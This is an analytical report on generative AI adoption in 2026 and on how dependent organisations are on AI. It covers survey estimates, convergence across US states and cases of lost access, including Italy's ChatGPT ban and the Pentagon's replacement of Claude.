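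Money, skilled staff and control over the technology may help explain why AI companies are ahead, but the kind of work probably matters more, because AT&T had all three and still took about two decades to convert most of its network. Code written by an AI system is a text file, just like code written by a person, so the tools around it can stay the same. Software companies already had automated tests to catch many errors and records of earlier versions that let them undo a bad change. Customers rarely ask who wrote a program, and no regulator had to approve the switch. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, Anthropic could automate one task without losing much of β. It was also a young company, founded in 2021, whereas AT&T had spent four decades building its business around operators.

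If this explanation is right, AI companies are an early example of how software work will change elsewhere, but an exception for most other work. Software teams in banks, shops and government departments should follow within a few years, well before the same organisations change how they approve loans or pay benefits. If those teams are still writing most of their code by hand several years from now, the explanation is wrong, and AI companies differ in some way that others cannot easily copy.

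Software is also a special case because organisations buy so much of it from others. A hospital or power company can come to rely on AI-written code as soon as its suppliers change how they work, even if it has reorganised nothing itself and would say in a survey that it doesn't use AI.

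## How widely and how deeply AI is used in 2026

Most evidence on how far AI has spread comes from surveys of people and firms. These surveys miss use that respondents cannot see, such as AI-written code in a supplier's software, and their estimates of AI use among American firms differ by more than a factor of four. They still show clearly that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, has reached more people in its first few years than the personal computer or the internet did, though it assists with only a small part of those people's work.

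### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares generative AI with the PC by copying, as closely as possible, the wording of a US government survey from forty years earlier. In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the government's main household employment survey, began asking people whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. The main question in the 2024 study was "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

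The economists surveyed an online panel in August and November 2024 and collected about 10,000 responses from Americans aged 18 to 64. The panel's members volunteer for surveys, so they may be keener on technology than other people, and weighting the answers by age, education and occupation cannot correct for that. The economists therefore compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. The online panel's figure was 29 per cent some months later, so the panel does not seem to overstate use much.

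To compare the PC, the internet and generative AI at the same age, Bick and colleagues counted years from each technology's first mass-market product. They used August 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its PC; April 1995 for the internet, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and the internet opened to commercial traffic; and November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT was released.

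Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39 per cent of respondents used generative AI. By comparison, 20 per cent of Americans of the same age used a computer three years after the IBM PC's release, and the internet reached 20 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after seven. Generative AI was barely ahead at work, where 27 per cent of workers used it, against 25 per cent for computers. Its lead came from use outside work, which was 34 per cent for AI and 5 per cent for computers. Home computers were expensive in 1984, while anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free.

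Later data allow both generative AI and computers to be compared at three years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of working-age adults using generative AI at 56 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, puts the share of workers using it for work at 41 per cent. The equivalent shares for computers at the same age were 20 and 25 per cent.

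Part of that wider lead comes from a revision. The economists raised their estimate for late 2024 from 39 to 45 per cent in the version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that *Management Science* published in 2026. Their current series puts use at work in the same period at 31 to 33 per cent instead of 27. The revision is larger than the two-point gap that first separated AI from computers at work, and it changed their conclusion from AI spreading "as fast as" the PC to AI spreading faster.

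#### What another start date does

Bick and colleagues chose their start dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the first mass-market product of each technology. They acknowledge that three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, had already gone on sale in 1977. PC adoption looks much slower if counted from that year, and generative AI adoption also looks slower if counted from the invention of the transformer in 2017. The table shows how long each technology took to reach a similar level of use under different start dates.

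| Level of use | Start date | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Computers: 25% of workers in 1984 | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 |
| | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | 7 |
| Generative AI: 27% of workers in 2024 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 |
| | Transformer, 2017 | 7 |
| Internet: 60% of people in 2002 | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 7 |
| | Present communication protocol, 1983 | 19 |
| Generative AI: 62% of working-age adults in 2026 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 |
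| | Transformer, 2017 | 9 |

Measured from the launch of ChatGPT, generative AI spread faster than the PC and the internet, whichever start dates are used for those two. Measured from the invention of the transformer, it was four years slower than the IBM PC at work and two years slower than the internet overall. The ChatGPT date is fairer because it marks a public launch, as the dates for the older technologies do. But part of AI's speed from that date is due to the computers, phones and internet connections already in place, which took decades to spread.

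The 1984 figure for computers also overstates PC adoption. The survey asked about computers of any kind, so it counted clerks at mainframe terminals, which companies had used long before 1981. PC adoption at work after three years must have been below 25 per cent.

### Most users are occasional users

By May 2026, 62 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which collects results from several surveys. Nearly 90 per cent of them used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15 per cent of working-age Americans, used it every day.

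The share of people using AI at work rose from 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Gallup's figures and those of Bick and colleagues are still rising towards 50 per cent, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a recent fall in use for work. Together, the first two are better evidence than the third, but use may be levelling off in some kinds of work.

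Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers about detailed tasks and found that at least one in five used generative AI in 80 per cent of occupations and for 40 per cent of tasks, though in most of these occupations and tasks fewer than half did. Even among people who do similar work, some use AI for many of their tasks and others for few. An office whose staff differ this much has no common procedure built around AI, which suggests that most use is still a matter of personal habit.

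### Why estimates for firms run from 18 to 78 per cent

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the American figure at 78 per cent, based on a survey that overlapped with the start of that period. The survey, conducted with central banks, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives and found that 71 per cent of firms used AI in the United Kingdom, 65 per cent in Germany and 59 per cent in Australia.

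Different questions account for much of the gap. The Census Bureau asks a single question about the past two weeks, while Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies to tick, including machine learning for data processing, image tools and robotics. A list reminds people of uses they might not think of as AI. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used AI only for marketing could truthfully answer no. The new wording covers "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve 2026). The Census figure was 7 per cent in early 2025 and 17 per cent when the new question began, so much of that rise came from the wording. Growth was fast even under the old question, at 68 per cent in the year to September 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

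*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of American firms would report using AI if the government asked as European statistical offices do. European firms report both whether they use AI for production and whether they use it for anything, and the two shares move closely together across countries. Applying that relationship to the share of American firms that use AI for production gives 34 per cent, twice the Census result.

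Yotzov and colleagues give more weight to firms with more employees, and without those weights the share of American firms that report using AI drops from 78 to 69 per cent. Large firms also appear to be over-represented, since about 30 per cent of the firms in the American panel have at least 100 employees, compared with about 2 per cent of all American firms. Executives first answered a question about their own use of AI, which may have made them more likely to say that their firm used it.

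The share of firms that use AI understates how much of the economy uses it, because larger firms are more likely to be users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 analysis of a special Census questionnaire, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. In the same months, about 41 per cent of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. Even if every worker in the firms that reported AI use was using it, another 9 in every 100 workers would have been using it in firms that reported none. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, so the exact number is uncertain, but the likely explanation is that many employees use AI without telling whoever answers the survey for their firm. Managers who don't know about this use cannot check it or plan for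 losing access to the AI.

#### Firms expect few new users and larger effects

Firms that have adopted AI usually use it in only a few parts of the business. The special Census questionnaire asked about 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service, and 57 per cent of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent did not use it. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

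In the latest round of the executive survey, which ran in seven countries between May and July 2026, executives expected the share of firms using some form of AI to rise by only 4 percentage points over three years. In most of the countries, they expected fewer firms to be using generative AI, with the largest expected falls in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. They expected growth in other uses, such as machine learning for data processing and robotics.

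These forecasts concern how many firms will use AI (the extensive margin). The same executives also seem to expect firms that already use AI to get much more from it (the intensive margin). In the earlier round, they estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 per cent over the previous three years and would raise it by 1.4 per cent over the next three, about five times as much. Businesses have predicted their own adoption well over short periods. In early 2025 about 9 per cent told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and according to the Federal Reserve the actual share was close to that. Nobody has yet been able to test a three-year forecast of this kind, and AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected.

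### Europe and the United States

*Mind the Gap*, by Bick and colleagues, compares answers to the same questions asked in seven countries in January and February 2026, so its figures are easier to compare than those from separate national surveys. In the United States, 43 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job, against an average of 32 per cent in the six European countries. The European figures ranged from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in the United Kingdom.

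These gaps are easier to judge as usage lags. The share of American workers using AI passed Britain's 36 per cent in the middle of 2025, so Britain was a little more than half a year behind. It passed Italy's 26 per cent before the third quarter of 2024, when the American series starts at 33 per cent, so Italy was at least a year and a half behind. Lags for older technologies were often decades long, but a year and a half is nearly half of the time since ChatGPT appeared.

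Countries differ more in how much workers use AI than in how many workers use it. American workers spent 5.2 per cent of all working hours using generative AI, about double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The United Kingdom is close to the United States in how many workers use AI but far behind in how much they use it. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern for poor countries and older technologies.

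The gap is also growing. Between mid-2025 and early 2026 the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Bick and colleagues attribute 55 per cent of the gap to differences in workers and workplaces, chiefly occupation, industry and firm size. They can account for nearly all of it when they include whether employers encourage workers to use AI. Encouragement may not be the cause, because employers are more likely to encourage a tool that already suits their work. If it is the cause, the lag could close quickly, because a company can change its policy much faster than a country can change its mix of industries.

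About 8 per cent of firms in the European Union with at least ten employees used AI in 2021, and the share had hardly changed by 2023. It then rose to 14 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. In 2025 the share ranged from more than 35 per cent in Denmark, Finland and Sweden to less than 10 per cent in Poland, Bulgaria and Romania.

### How fast AI is spreading across American states

Kalyani and colleagues estimated that jobs involving a new technology take about half a century to spread evenly across American cities. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) calculated that use per person of its own product, Claude, could become equal across the states within two to five years.

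The calculation starts from an index for each state, which is the state's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. An index of 2 means that people there use Claude twice as much as the state's population would predict. Anthropic assumes that every state moves towards an index of 1 in a regular way:

index this quarter = (index last quarter)^β

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line that a regression can fit:

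ln(index this quarter) = β × ln(index last quarter)

Each quarter, the distance from equality, measured in logarithms, shrinks to β times what it was. A β of 1 means no convergence, and a smaller β means faster convergence. The time needed for half of the distance to disappear is:

half-life in quarters = ln(0.5) / ln(β)

Anthropic compared August with November 2025 and estimated β at about 0.77, which gives a half-life of −0.693 / −0.261, or about 2.7 quarters. A state with an index of 2 would fall to about 1.28 after a year. With a β of 0.99, it would still be at about 1.95. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's estimates and also gives the time to close 90 per cent of the distance.

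| β | Source of the value | Half-life (years) | Time to close 90% of the gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Simple regression | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.86 | Corrected for noise, weighted by population | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.89 | Corrected for noise, unweighted | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | Benchmark for twentieth-century technologies | 17 | 57 |

The 0.77 is probably too low because of noise. Anthropic samples conversations at random, so some states look like heavier users than they are by chance. Their index usually drops in the next sample, which looks like convergence even if nobody has changed their behaviour. To correct for this, Anthropic predicted each state's August index from the occupations of its workers, which are unrelated to the sampling noise. This gave estimates of 0.86 and 0.89, which imply slower convergence but are imprecise. Only the 0.89 differs from 1 at the 10 per cent level of significance,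 so the data for one quarter barely rule out no convergence.

Anthropic assumed the 0.99 because it implies a pace similar to that of past technologies. The 57 years it implies is close to the 54 that Kalyani and colleagues estimated by following each technology over time. When Anthropic says AI is spreading about ten times faster, it is therefore comparing an estimate for chatbot use in 50 states and Washington, D.C. with one for job advertisements in 917 urban areas. People can start using a chatbot long before local employers advertise for staff who know it, and a state's average hides differences between its cities and countryside.

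Two months after the first report, Anthropic (2026) added a second quarter of data in its March report, *Learning curves*, and projected equal use across the states in five to nine years. The projected date is three or four years later than in the first report. If the new range uses the same 90 per cent threshold, it corresponds to a β of about 0.89 to 0.94. Anthropic's next report, based on data from spring 2026, gives no new estimate for the states in its main text. Another quarter of data could change the projection again.

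The assumption that all states will end up using Claude at the same rate is also doubtful. Anthropic found that the share of a state's workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states, and those shares change slowly. Washington, D.C. and Virginia may keep using Claude more than average for as long as they have more programmers, in which case states would settle at different levels of use.

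The sample includes only one vendor's users, who are unlike the American workforce. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees. The survey figure is close to those occupations' share of Claude use. The state figures are based on the Claude.ai chat service, and programmers have been moving their work from it to tools that connect to the model directly. If they leave the chat service, measured use in states with many programmers falls towards the average and the index shows convergence, although AI use in those states may be growing faster than anywhere else.

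Claude use is converging across American states but not yet across countries, whose incomes differ much more. The 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 45 per cent of population-adjusted Claude use in November 2025 and 48 per cent in February 2026.

### How much of the work AI assists

Hours of use measure the depth of AI use better than the number of users does. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives both measures as shares for the United States. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent. The share of all working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent.

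The two figures can be separated into the two margins, as with payment cards:

share of hours with AI = (share of workers who use AI in a week) × (share of those workers' hours with AI)

If users work average hours, each spent about 14.5 per cent of working time using AI at the start and 16 per cent at the end, or 5.8 and 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. The number of users grew by 39 per cent in under two years, while time per user grew by only about 11 per cent, so roughly three-quarters of the growth in total hours of use came from new users. New users may well use AI less than early adopters do, which would lower the average and hide some of the increase among people who have used AI for longer.

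The levels are less certain than the changes because respondents chose bands such as "15 to 59 minutes" a day. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives a range of 1 to 7 per cent of hours for late 2024. The time workers thought they had saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of hours, a smaller proportional increase than in the time they spent with AI.

AI has therefore reached many people quickly, but the amount they use it has risen much more slowly. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk by a scholar of technology published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes adoption so far as "totally normal, and boring even". That describes the hours of use fairly well, but it poorly describes the share of people who use AI, which passed 60 per cent in about half the time the internet took. The share of working hours that AI assists is still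 low but is growing quickly. AI will assist a quarter of American working hours in about 2041 if that share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about 2032 if it keeps growing at the same rate of about 28 per cent a year.

Software is the main exception to shallow use. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up a third of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 and nearly half of the traffic from companies that connect their own systems to Claude. These figures don't measure how much of the world's programming AI does. AI writes more than 90 per cent of new code at Anthropic, but surveys of working hours cannot give the share for the whole economy because they measure how long people used AI, not what it produced.

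Hours of use also become a worse measure of depth as people hand over whole tasks. Anthropic found that writing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's ordinary chat service, but only one human instruction in Claude Code, its tool for longer and more independent work. The Claude Code user would report less time with AI even though the AI had done more of the job. Companies' automated systems, which accounted for about three-quarters of the traffic from connected software in the January report, may take no employee time at all. A firm could therefore hand much of a process to AI while its staff reported fewer hours of use.

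## What it means to depend on a technology

Hours of use measure how much work people do with a tool, but not what would happen if the tool stopped working. If an office that uses AI all day to draft letters lost it, the main effect could be slower correspondence. An ambulance service might use AI for only a few minutes a day, to decide which patients to reach first, and be in serious trouble within an hour of losing it.

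### Harm per day and days to a substitute

Whether a loss would do serious harm before a substitute is ready depends mainly on how much harm each day without the technology does and how many days it takes to get a substitute working. If the harm is the same every day, the total is:

total harm = harm per day × (days to a substitute − days covered by reserves)

Reserves are whatever keeps things going in the meantime, such as batteries, stocks or spare staff. If they outlast the wait, there is no harm. In Lancaster the batteries at mobile phone base stations ran out early in the blackout, so they made little difference. Batteries that lasted two days would have kept the phones working without reducing the base stations' need for electricity.

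Dependence on a technology is the rate of loss while it is unavailable multiplied by the time needed to replace it, so dependence is low if either is low. A supermarket loses sales every minute it cannot take cards, but it can quickly switch to a spare terminal. A museum might wait a month for a new ticketing system and lose almost nothing, because its staff can sell paper tickets.

In practice, the harm from losing a technology changes from day to day. A company that loses its payroll software may not notice until payday. Over months or years, people find other ways of working and the daily harm falls, though perhaps not to zero. Dependence concerns the harm before everyone has adjusted, while the harm that remains afterward measures how useful the technology was.

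How much harm counts as "serious" is a judgement that differs between a town and a country. Applying the definition also requires saying exactly what is lost. An organisation that loses one company's AI model can switch to a rival's, but if all AI models disappear, the substitute is people, and those who used to do the work may have left. An organisation can therefore depend on AI without depending on any particular AI company.

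### Wide use, over-trust and lock-in

Wide use does not imply dependence. Google's Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of the world's web browsing, but if it failed tomorrow, most people with a computer could switch within a few minutes to the browser that came with it.

Over-trust, which researchers call automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is a separate problem from dependence because it does harm while the tool is running, as when a doctor accepts a wrong reading of a scan, and taking the tool away would end that harm. The two problems can still make each other worse, because someone who stops checking may forget how to do the work unaided, and switching to a substitute then takes longer.

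Lock-in is the cost of switching to another product, whereas dependence matters when the current one stops working without warning. A firm with ten years of records in one accounting program may find it very expensive to move them, but it can spread the move over a year while the old program keeps running. British households, by contrast, can change electricity supplier online at almost no cost, yet few could manage for long without electricity.

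### A security update and a clock signal

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, which was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some broadcasters went off the air. The crashes did so much damage despite affecting a small share of machines because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that run essential services.

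CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed every time they started could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete a file. About 97 per cent were working again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days. Its main American rivals recovered sooner, partly because Delta's system for assigning crews to flights could not catch up with the backlog. Knowing which airlines used CrowdStrike would not have been enough to predict which would suffer most.

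Dependence on the Global Positioning System (GPS) is less visible. Its satellites carry atomic clocks, and a receiver can use their signals to tell the time to well within a millionth of a second. Telecoms companies use this timing to synchronise neighbouring base stations, and power companies use it to compare readings from distant parts of the grid and to locate faults. On 26 January 2016, as the US Air Force retired an old satellite, several others began to broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 microseconds. Telecoms equipment raised alarms for about 12 hours, and the error disrupted some digital radio broadcasts in Britain.

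A base station that loses its GPS signal can fall back on its own clock, which drifts. A good clock stays accurate enough for days and a cheap one for hours, so two phone networks that seem identical to customers can differ greatly in how much they depend on GPS. Power companies depend on GPS less, because current keeps flowing when their monitoring equipment loses the time signal.

The US government took years to officially recognize this dependence. President Reagan promised in 1983 that civilians would be able to use GPS, and the system reached its initial operating capability in December 1993. In 1998 President Clinton ordered a study of how much American transport relied on it. The Department of Transportation's Volpe Center published the study in September 2001, warning that reliance was growing and recommending backups. That was 18 years after Reagan's promise, but less than 8 years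 after the system began operating.

Setting up a substitute for GPS took even longer. In 2010 the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a ground-based radio navigation system that could have been the basis for a backup. A 2018 law required the Department of Transportation to set up a backup for GPS timing within two years, subject to funding, but the deadline passed without one.

### Putting a price on the loss

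Economists have tried to calculate what a society would lose without a technology since at least the 1960s. The best-known attempt is by Robert Fogel, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), who asked how much worse off the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. Fogel's measure, the social saving, compares the cost of moving goods by rail with the cost of moving the same goods by boat and wagon:

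social saving = (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton by rail) × tons that went by rail

The answer for farm products was about 2.7 per cent of gross national product, and less if the country had responded by digging more canals and improving its roads. Fogel concluded that railways were not indispensable to American growth, contrary to what many historians had thought.

Critics objected that canals and rivers could not have taken all that extra freight at 1890 prices, which would make the true saving larger. Holding the tonnage fixed, on the other hand, overstates the saving, because farmers facing higher costs would have shipped less. The calculation also leaves out factories that existed only because railways gave them distant customers. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) estimated the loss to agriculture from the fall in land values if every county had lost its rail access to markets,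 and arrived at 3.2 per cent of gross national product, close to Fogel's figure. Hornbeck and Rotemberg later included manufacturing and allowed for the possibility that many counties produced too little before the railways reached them. They found that productivity in the whole economy would have been more than a quarter lower without the railways.

All of these figures describe an America that never had railways, or that had fully adjusted to being without them. None measures the effect of every train stopping one morning in 1890, with cities holding a few days' food and no canal boats ready to replace the trains. A society can depend on a technology with a small social saving if adjusting to its loss takes a long time.

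Estimates for GPS come closer to measuring dependence because they assume a sudden loss. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the cost of a 30-day outage at about $1 billion a day, or roughly 2 per cent of America's daily output at the time. The cost could be 50 per cent higher in April and May, when farmers use satellite guidance to plant. A 2017 study by the consultancy London Economics for the British government put the cost of a five-day loss of satellite navigation at £5.2 billion, or nearly a fifth of Britain's output over that period.

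British society was surely not nine times as dependent on satellites as American society. Most of the British figure comes from road traffic, shipping and the emergency services, and it includes losses, such as drivers' time, that are not part of economic output. The gap between the two studies gives some idea of how uncertain such estimates are, even for a single technology that engineers understand well.

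### When AI was taken away

Companies and governments have already cut off users' access to AI several times, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by accident. Each time, people could still use something similar.

| What people lost | When | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks in April 2023 | Coding assistants, and ChatGPT itself through a connection that hid the user's location |
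| ChatGPT, in part | More than ten hours on 10 June 2025 | Rival chatbots |
| ChatGPT, Claude and many websites | Several hours on 18 November 2025 | Services that did not rely on the network company Cloudflare |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Other Claude models and rival companies' models |
| Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks | A handover from February to October 2026 | Claude, until its replacements were ready |

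#### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month. This let economists compare Italian software developers with those elsewhere, using public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

The first result came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days, then recovered. Output was measured by whether a developer published a finished version of a program. Only about 2.4 per cent of these developers did so on a given day, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. It appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures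 of their activity did not change significantly.

The economists replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The new sample had more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and covered four working days before the ban and four after. The share of Italian developers who did productive work on a given day did not change significantly. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent, so a collapse in output is very unlikely. But the developers closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Those with newer accounts were about 10 per cent more likely to be active in the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

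A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, Italian developers' productivity, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 per cent, and their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4 per cent. Developers who had written little code lost the most productivity, whereas the shorter study found that such developers did slightly better without ChatGPT.

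The longer period is more convincing, because software takes weeks to develop and four days may mostly show how people reacted to the news. But both studies compare one country with a few others, so any other event that affected Italian programmers that month would look like an effect of the ban. The 6.4 per cent is also an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been using it and the others lost nothing, users would have lost about 19 per cent on average.

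Even that would be an inconvenience, not serious harm, and developers could switch to a substitute within minutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Italian searches for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country, and noted that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stayed available. The ban is also a poor guide to the present because ChatGPT in 2023 answered questions and wrote short passages of code. A company whose AI agents now write most of its software would lose much more from a similar ban than Italian developers did.

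#### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order cut off customers worldwide from two AI models. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order, issued on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and foreign employees of Anthropic. The company said it would have to disable both models for everyone to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

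Customers had no time to prepare for the order, but it named only Anthropic's two most advanced models. A company using Fable 5 could move to another Claude model or to a competitor's, so it lost the difference in quality between the models and the time it took to move. For most tasks, that loss is much smaller than the value of AI itself. The episode is therefore better evidence of how suddenly access can end than of how much companies depend on AI. A hospital that plans for a power cut knows roughly how long repairs take, but no engineer could have said on 12 June how long this interruption would last.

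#### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The US Department of Defense had longer to prepare for losing Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department rejected those limits. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that he gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider.

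A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called it "simple to swap out the models" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The work around the swap was slower. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Users also had to learn the new model's mistakes, and Kahn expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias at first because they would still be looking for Claude's typical errors.

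In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, 195 days after the order and past the six-month deadline, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence data, had switched "months ago". In October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC account cited by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. The BBC's sources said that some military work, including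 operations against Iran, had used Claude until the beginning of that month.

A complete replacement therefore took more than seven months. That period measures lock-in, because Claude kept working throughout and the military could move one system at a time. If Claude had stopped on the first day, the department might have waived some approvals and installed a rival within weeks, or it might have sent analysts back to reading satellite images unaided. The handover gives no direct evidence of how much harm either outcome would have caused.

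The military's move away from Claude gives some indirect evidence of dependence. Hegseth said the military would never be "held hostage" by a technology company, yet he allowed six months for the change, and commanders went on using Claude during a conflict after the government had called its maker a security risk. They probably thought that stopping at once would be worse than continuing. But Claude had mostly summarised information in a few tightly controlled places, Kahn said, and it had no connection to weapons. Michael told reporters that many users preferred the new models, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reasons to present the change as a success.

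Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the outcome of the dispute. The department had now approved several models in advance, so it could replace one of them faster. Private companies that needed fewer approvals moved much sooner. Within about a week of the order, ten defence start-ups backed by one investor had stopped using Claude for defence work and were switching to another service, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

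#### Removing Chinese models

American lawmakers have warned that some AI would be much harder to remove. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They warned that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

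Replacing network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE has taken years and billions of dollars. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, committee chairman Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recall that Congress was warned about the equipment in 2012. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Garbarino and Moolenaar write that replacing products built on Chinese AI models "can take months of work". They worry more about finding these products, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

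Months is the more plausible estimate for replacing a model whose location is known, because the work doesn't involve climbing masts, and it is close to the Pentagon's seven months. Finding the models first could take much longer, and the chairmen don't estimate how long.

By a rough estimate, Airbnb depends much more on having some AI model than on having the one it uses now. It uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb could customise and test another model while it kept using Qwen. Without any AI, it would need about 6,700 more hours of work a day if each interaction took a human agent five minutes, or some 950 people working seven hours each.

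Open weights also change who can cause a sudden loss. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that runs on American computers, whereas one order in June made Fable 5 unavailable to every customer. A company that runs its own copy could still lose the use of it if someone discovers a hidden flaw in the model or the company's own government bans it. The chairmen also note that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so upgrading could become more expensive even if the old copy keeps working.

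### Could every model fail at once?

Rival models are a good substitute only if they do not fail together. On 10 June 2025, a faulty update to OpenAI's servers made ChatGPT partly unavailable for more than ten hours, but people could turn to Claude or Google's Gemini. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users, as did the social network X, because all three relied on Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and protects them from attack. Customers who paid for both AI services to have a backup could lose access to both at once. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

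Rival models can also share chips, data centres and power supplies, and a law or security order could cover several companies' models. Even if only one large provider failed, its customers would all turn to the others, which might not have enough computing capacity to serve them. The Italian developers were too few to cause such a shortage.

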